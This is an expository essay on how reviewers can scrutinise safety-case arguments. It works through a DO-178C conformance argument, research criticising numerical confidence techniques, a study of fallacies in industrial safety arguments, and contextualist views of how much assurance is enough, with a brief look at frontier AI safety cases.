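So the procedure leaves it to an opponent to decide when the argument can stop, but the writer invents that opponent. If the engineers testing the press never thought about clearing jams, the opponent they imagine probably won't either. Bloomfield and Rushby have the same difficulty. They call indefeasibility the "stopping condition" for developing and assessing a case, but whether anyone can imagine a further doubt depends on who is trying. Their best answer is to use real opponents. They recommend recording each doubt and how the engineers resolved it, and they suggest that a different team could write a countercase, an argument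 that the system is not safe. People who did not design the tests are more likely to ask what happens when the press jams.

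## What reviewers should check

The 2023 procedure asks writers to imagine an opponent, and a reviewer can be a real one. McCardel and colleagues wrote its four steps for people constructing an argument, not judging one, but a reviewer can work through the same steps on somebody else's argument, asking what the cited item is supposed to show and what else would have to be true.

### Reviewing a DO-178C finding

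One of their examples starts from something aviation reviewers often see, a finding that software conforms to DO-178C. In a diagram this might be a circle labelled "DO-178C assessment", which could mean the audit, its result or the report, the ambiguity that Graydon and Holloway had pointed out in 2015. Written out, the argument is:

- X: Assessors judged that the software meets the objectives of DO-178C at level B, the second most demanding level.
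- B1: Qualified people carried out the assessment.
- B2: An assessment by qualified people is enough to show that software meets the objectives.
- B3: Meeting the objectives ensures that this software is of adequate quality.
- Therefore, very likely, Y: In this application, the software does what the system requirements ask of it.

X is about a judgement, so it remains true even if the assessors were wrong. The other premises have to do the rest.

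B1 is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can ask who the assessors were and what experience they had. That experience needs to qualify them to assess this particular software, since someone who has audited conventional code for twenty years may not know what to look for in a neural network.

B2 is harder to check. McCardel and colleagues point out that no assessor has time to review everything the developers produced, so even a rigorous audit can miss something. A reviewer should therefore find out how much the assessors looked at and how they chose it. If only one test record contained a serious mistake and the assessors opened a tenth of the records at random, they had a one in ten chance of opening that record. The reviewer should also ask what the assessors found. If a small sample contained many mistakes, the unopened records probably contain more, even if the developers corrected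 every mistake the assessors reported.

Even if B1 and B2 are both certain, the reviewer knows only that the software meets the objectives. As Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, no objective in DO-178C directly measures whether software is correct or how it affects safety. The objectives concern things an assessor can check, such as whether developers reviewed the requirements and whether the tests exercised enough of the program's structure. The argument therefore depends mostly on B3 to connect meeting these objectives with having working software.

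B3 is also the premise most likely to be too strong. McCardel and colleagues call it implausible that every piece of software conforming to DO-178C meets all its safety requirements. B3 is limited to "this software" and to "adequate" quality, but under it, meeting the objectives still *ensures* that quality, and it is hard to see how that quality could be adequate if the software did not meet its requirements. A reviewer could reasonably ask the writer to weaken B3 or argue for it. The authors suggest that B3 could fail because the standard may be flawed or may not suit the techniques the developers used, such as neural networks.

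### Does the standard work?

The safety record is the obvious support for B3. Holloway (2015) noted in *Explicate '78* that compliance with DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. McCardel and colleagues call the record of software developed to DO-178C excellent, though they add that people sometimes find defects in that software.

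Graydon and Holloway think this record is weak support for the standard. Careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, so the standard need not be what makes the software safe. Nobody has measured how closely conformance correlates with safety, and doing so would be hard because serious accidents are rare and assessors seem to differ in how strictly they apply the rules. A standard that worked for older systems may also work less well for a system with a more complex processor or more autonomy.

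In 2014 Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to find out whether such standards work, and the participants had several ideas of what "working" means. A standard might limit our uncertainty about how the software behaves, or prevent particular mistakes that have caused trouble before. It might teach developers good practice and keep incompetent ones out of the business. Or it might give certifiers leverage to demand a safer design.

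If the standard works mainly through leverage, a lenient assessor undermines B3 as well as B2. If it works mainly by keeping out incompetent developers, the team's history may be more informative than its files. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

Reviewers won't find a complete argument for B3 in the DO-178C committee's official rationale, which gives brief reasons for some of the standard's objectives but no overall argument. Holloway and Graydon's report for the Federal Aviation Administration, *Explicate '78* (2018), came out of a project to write that argument down.

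The good record of software approved under DO-178C is a fair reason to accept B3 if the software under review closely resembles that earlier software, and "very likely" then seems about right. If the software under review contains a neural network, the record is a much weaker reason, and the reviewer should ask for a separate argument about the network. Neither paper gives this advice, but it follows from what they say about B3.

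The reviewer should also read Y carefully, because it is the claim that the software meets its requirements, not that it is safe. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them. In their example, a car radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs a data link to the engine's controller. An attacker might use that link to reach the brakes, even though the radio does exactly what its designers wanted. In civil aviation, safety engineers are responsible for making sure that the requirements cover safety, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere for the argument that they do.

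### Should a reviewer accept a number for confidence?

McCardel and colleagues advise doubting any precise figure for the strength of evidence, even though "very likely" is vague and a reviewer may want a percentage instead. Even after a writer has settled on the background beliefs, they usually cannot calculate how probable the conclusion is. McCardel and colleagues borrow a warning from Sven Ove Hansson about the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating every decision as though it took place in a casino, where the odds are known.

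The doubtful figures in a safety case are those meant to measure how well an argument supports its conclusion. Reviewers need not reject other numbers, such as a failure rate calculated from tests, because that is a claim about the machine and they can check the conditions it depends on.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of the many methods researchers have proposed for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They first tried to reproduce each proposer's worked example. Then they altered the example, keeping the proposer's weights and formulas where they could, and checked whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for alteration.

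One technique, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims in which each claim's probability depends on the claims that feed into it. The example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The analyst is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the network calculates 89.46% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.40%.

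They also tried 99.9%, which gave 89.996%. All three results fit a simple formula, in which c is the confidence that the list is complete:

confidence in safety = 0.90 × c + 0.864 × (1 − c)

The second term is the problem because the network gives the system an 86.4% chance of being safe even if the list of hazards is certainly incomplete. Whether the engineers found all the hazards therefore hardly affects the calculated probability of safety.

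Six of the techniques allowed good evidence to hide bad or missing evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about a single hazard with evidence that mostly counted against the claim that it had been eliminated. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

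Another technique scores whether information exists about the competence of the people who wrote and checked the hazard log, the record of known hazards, so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence would earn a high score. Three techniques had analysts rate an item of evidence without saying what it was evidence for. Graydon and Holloway objected that a thing is evidence only because somebody has cited it in support of a claim. The 2023 paper starts from a similar idea.

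The proposers had little evidence to counter this. One pair had tested their technique on 31 master's students, but they used the same experiment to tune it, and students may not judge arguments as professionals do. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured only their expectations.

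### A repaired method and its limits

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, accepted much of this criticism and tried to build a method without the faults. They blamed some of the trouble on the fact that no earlier technique had defined what it means for evidence to support a claim, so experts' numbers reflected their own definitions. They also objected to terms like the second one in the formula above, because people can rarely estimate how probable a conclusion is when one of its premises is false.

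Their method leaves such terms out and calculates a lower limit on belief. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, that limit would be 0.90 × c, which falls from 76.5% to 0.09% when confidence in the hazard list collapses.

Nešić and colleagues then applied changes like Graydon and Holloway's to their own argument with 20 hazards. The starting figure of 0.56 fell to 0.057 when they added evidence against the claim about one hazard, and to 0.063 when they cut belief in the hazard identification to 0.1. One would expect large drops like these.

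The method still has a problem with counting hazards. The starting figure was 0.81 with two hazards, and each of the 18 extra hazards multiplied it by about 0.98. This is sensible if the extra hazards are new. But if an analyst has split one hazard into nineteen, the system is no more dangerous than before, and the figure should not fall much. Nešić and colleagues tested this only with a piece of evidence missing, when both figures were already low (0.08 and 0.057).

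They suggest that the score needed for acceptance should depend on how complex the system is, but leave the details to future work. They also set some of the inputs by hand, partly to get a starting figure like the one in the earlier study. So a reviewer who receives a score of 0.56 can't tell whether it is good enough. Graydon and Holloway had asked for stronger tests, such as whether different analysts get similar scores for the same argument and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

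The dispute was still open in 2025. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) list Nešić's method and work by Bloomfield and Rushby among the attempts to answer the criticism, without taking sides. Their own objection is that a number does not show how someone arrived at it. A guess and a careful measurement can both go into the calculation as 0.9, and nobody can tell from the result which was used.

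Graydon and Holloway propose marking each claim true, false or uncertain, and using "true" or "false" only where the knowledge behind the claim is strong or where someone can make sure an assumption holds. In their example, software finds cracks in photographs as well as human experts do. But nobody has ruled out that the experts would find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the software matches a physical inspection stays uncertain.

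This is easier to understand than 0.56, but it may be too strict. Hafver and colleagues would not accept any argument with remaining uncertainties, so if a reviewer marked B3 uncertain, the rule would seem to block a kind of software that has flown safely for decades. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

For now, reviewers can follow Graydon and Holloway's advice to test any new technique on extreme cases. If a writer offers a confidence figure, the reviewer can set confidence in the most important premise to almost zero and see whether the figure falls sharply. The reviewer should also ask what figure would have led to rejection, because the figure doesn't help anyone decide if nobody can answer.

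### Gaps in real arguments

Reviewers can find many flaws without calculating anything. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers read three industrial safety arguments separately, then agreed on which of their objections were sound. The study found 45 fallacies.

| Safety argument | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies in total |
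|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Reviewer A also made a third objection to the waste argument, which the two later agreed was mistaken.

The main claim in the first argument was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting claims was about whether the design was valid. The others were that various parts of the training had been specified, which could be true even if the training were useless. The airspace argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to another across a boundary. A reader does not need to be an air traffic controller to notice either problem, and Graydon and Holloway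 had picked arguments that people without expert knowledge could analyse.

The total of 45 fallacies overstates the number of separate mistakes, because 15 of them came from one faulty inference that the first argument repeated. Counting that inference once would leave 31. The sample was also small, with three arguments chosen from the eight found, and two of those three were preliminary. Fallacies in a safety argument also do not show that the system is unsafe.

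Even so, only 8 of the 45 fallacies appear in both reviewers' lists, and either reviewer working alone would have missed about 40% of the 45. This is partly because reviewer A stopped recording the repeated mistake after the first few times. But each reviewer also found two cases of ambiguous language in the first argument, and they were not the same two. Greenwell and colleagues were not trying to measure agreement, but their results suggest that an important argument should have at least two reviewers who compare notes only after they have finished.

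Safety cases in newer fields also leave out arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a safety case template for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence alone, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They cite Graydon and Holloway's study of confidence techniques but keep to the usual view of evidence in GSN. A reviewer using the 2023 procedure would go further. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tests, the reviewer could ask whether the tests covered the attacks that matter and whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities.

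### How much support is enough?

A reviewer can always think of another question, so they have to decide which ones the developers must answer. Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, approaches this decision through contextualism, the view that what counts as knowing something depends partly on the situation of the person talking about it.

In Chen's example, John reads reviews of a car, takes it for a test drive, looks up its crash tests and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that he doesn't know this, and that she doesn't either, because she understands only her own part. Chen thinks both can be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, just as a motorway can be flat even though a table is flatter. To know that the car is safe, a person must rule out the relevant ways it could be unsafe,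 and more of these are relevant for a safety engineer than for a customer.

When Holloway and Johnson asked experts how much confidence a standard deserves, the answers included "none at all" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different possible failures in mind. If so, a reviewer and a developer should agree on which failures the argument has to rule out before they discuss whether it succeeds. Chen sees regulation as a formal way of reaching this agreement. The levels in DO-178C partly serve this purpose, because they depend on how bad the consequences of a software failure would be.

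But the agreed range may not suit a new system. DO-178C defines its levels by how a software failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Graydon and Holloway note that for an aircraft with nobody on board, a crash may matter much less than a collision with an airliner.

The range also changes when the design changes. Chen describes an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If they share an operating system, a single bug could stop all three at once, and the chance could be as high as one in a thousand. Giving each computer different software reduces this risk but creates new ways for the computers to interact badly with the rest of the aircraft. A reviewer who approved the old design should therefore ask whether the change fixed the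 original problem and what else could now go wrong.

A reviewer can't use contextualism to decide which range is right. Chen allows that Jeanine may argue for her stricter standard because lives are at stake, and that someone else may reply that the extra certainty isn't worth what it takes to get. Even if the developer and the reviewer agree on a range, it may be incomplete, because both can overlook the same failure.

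Chen also warns that regulations can give the public false confidence if people think the rules cover more than they do. An engineer who inherits a signed safety case could make the same mistake. Reviewers can reduce this risk by recording which possible failures they considered, so the next reader knows what the approval covers.
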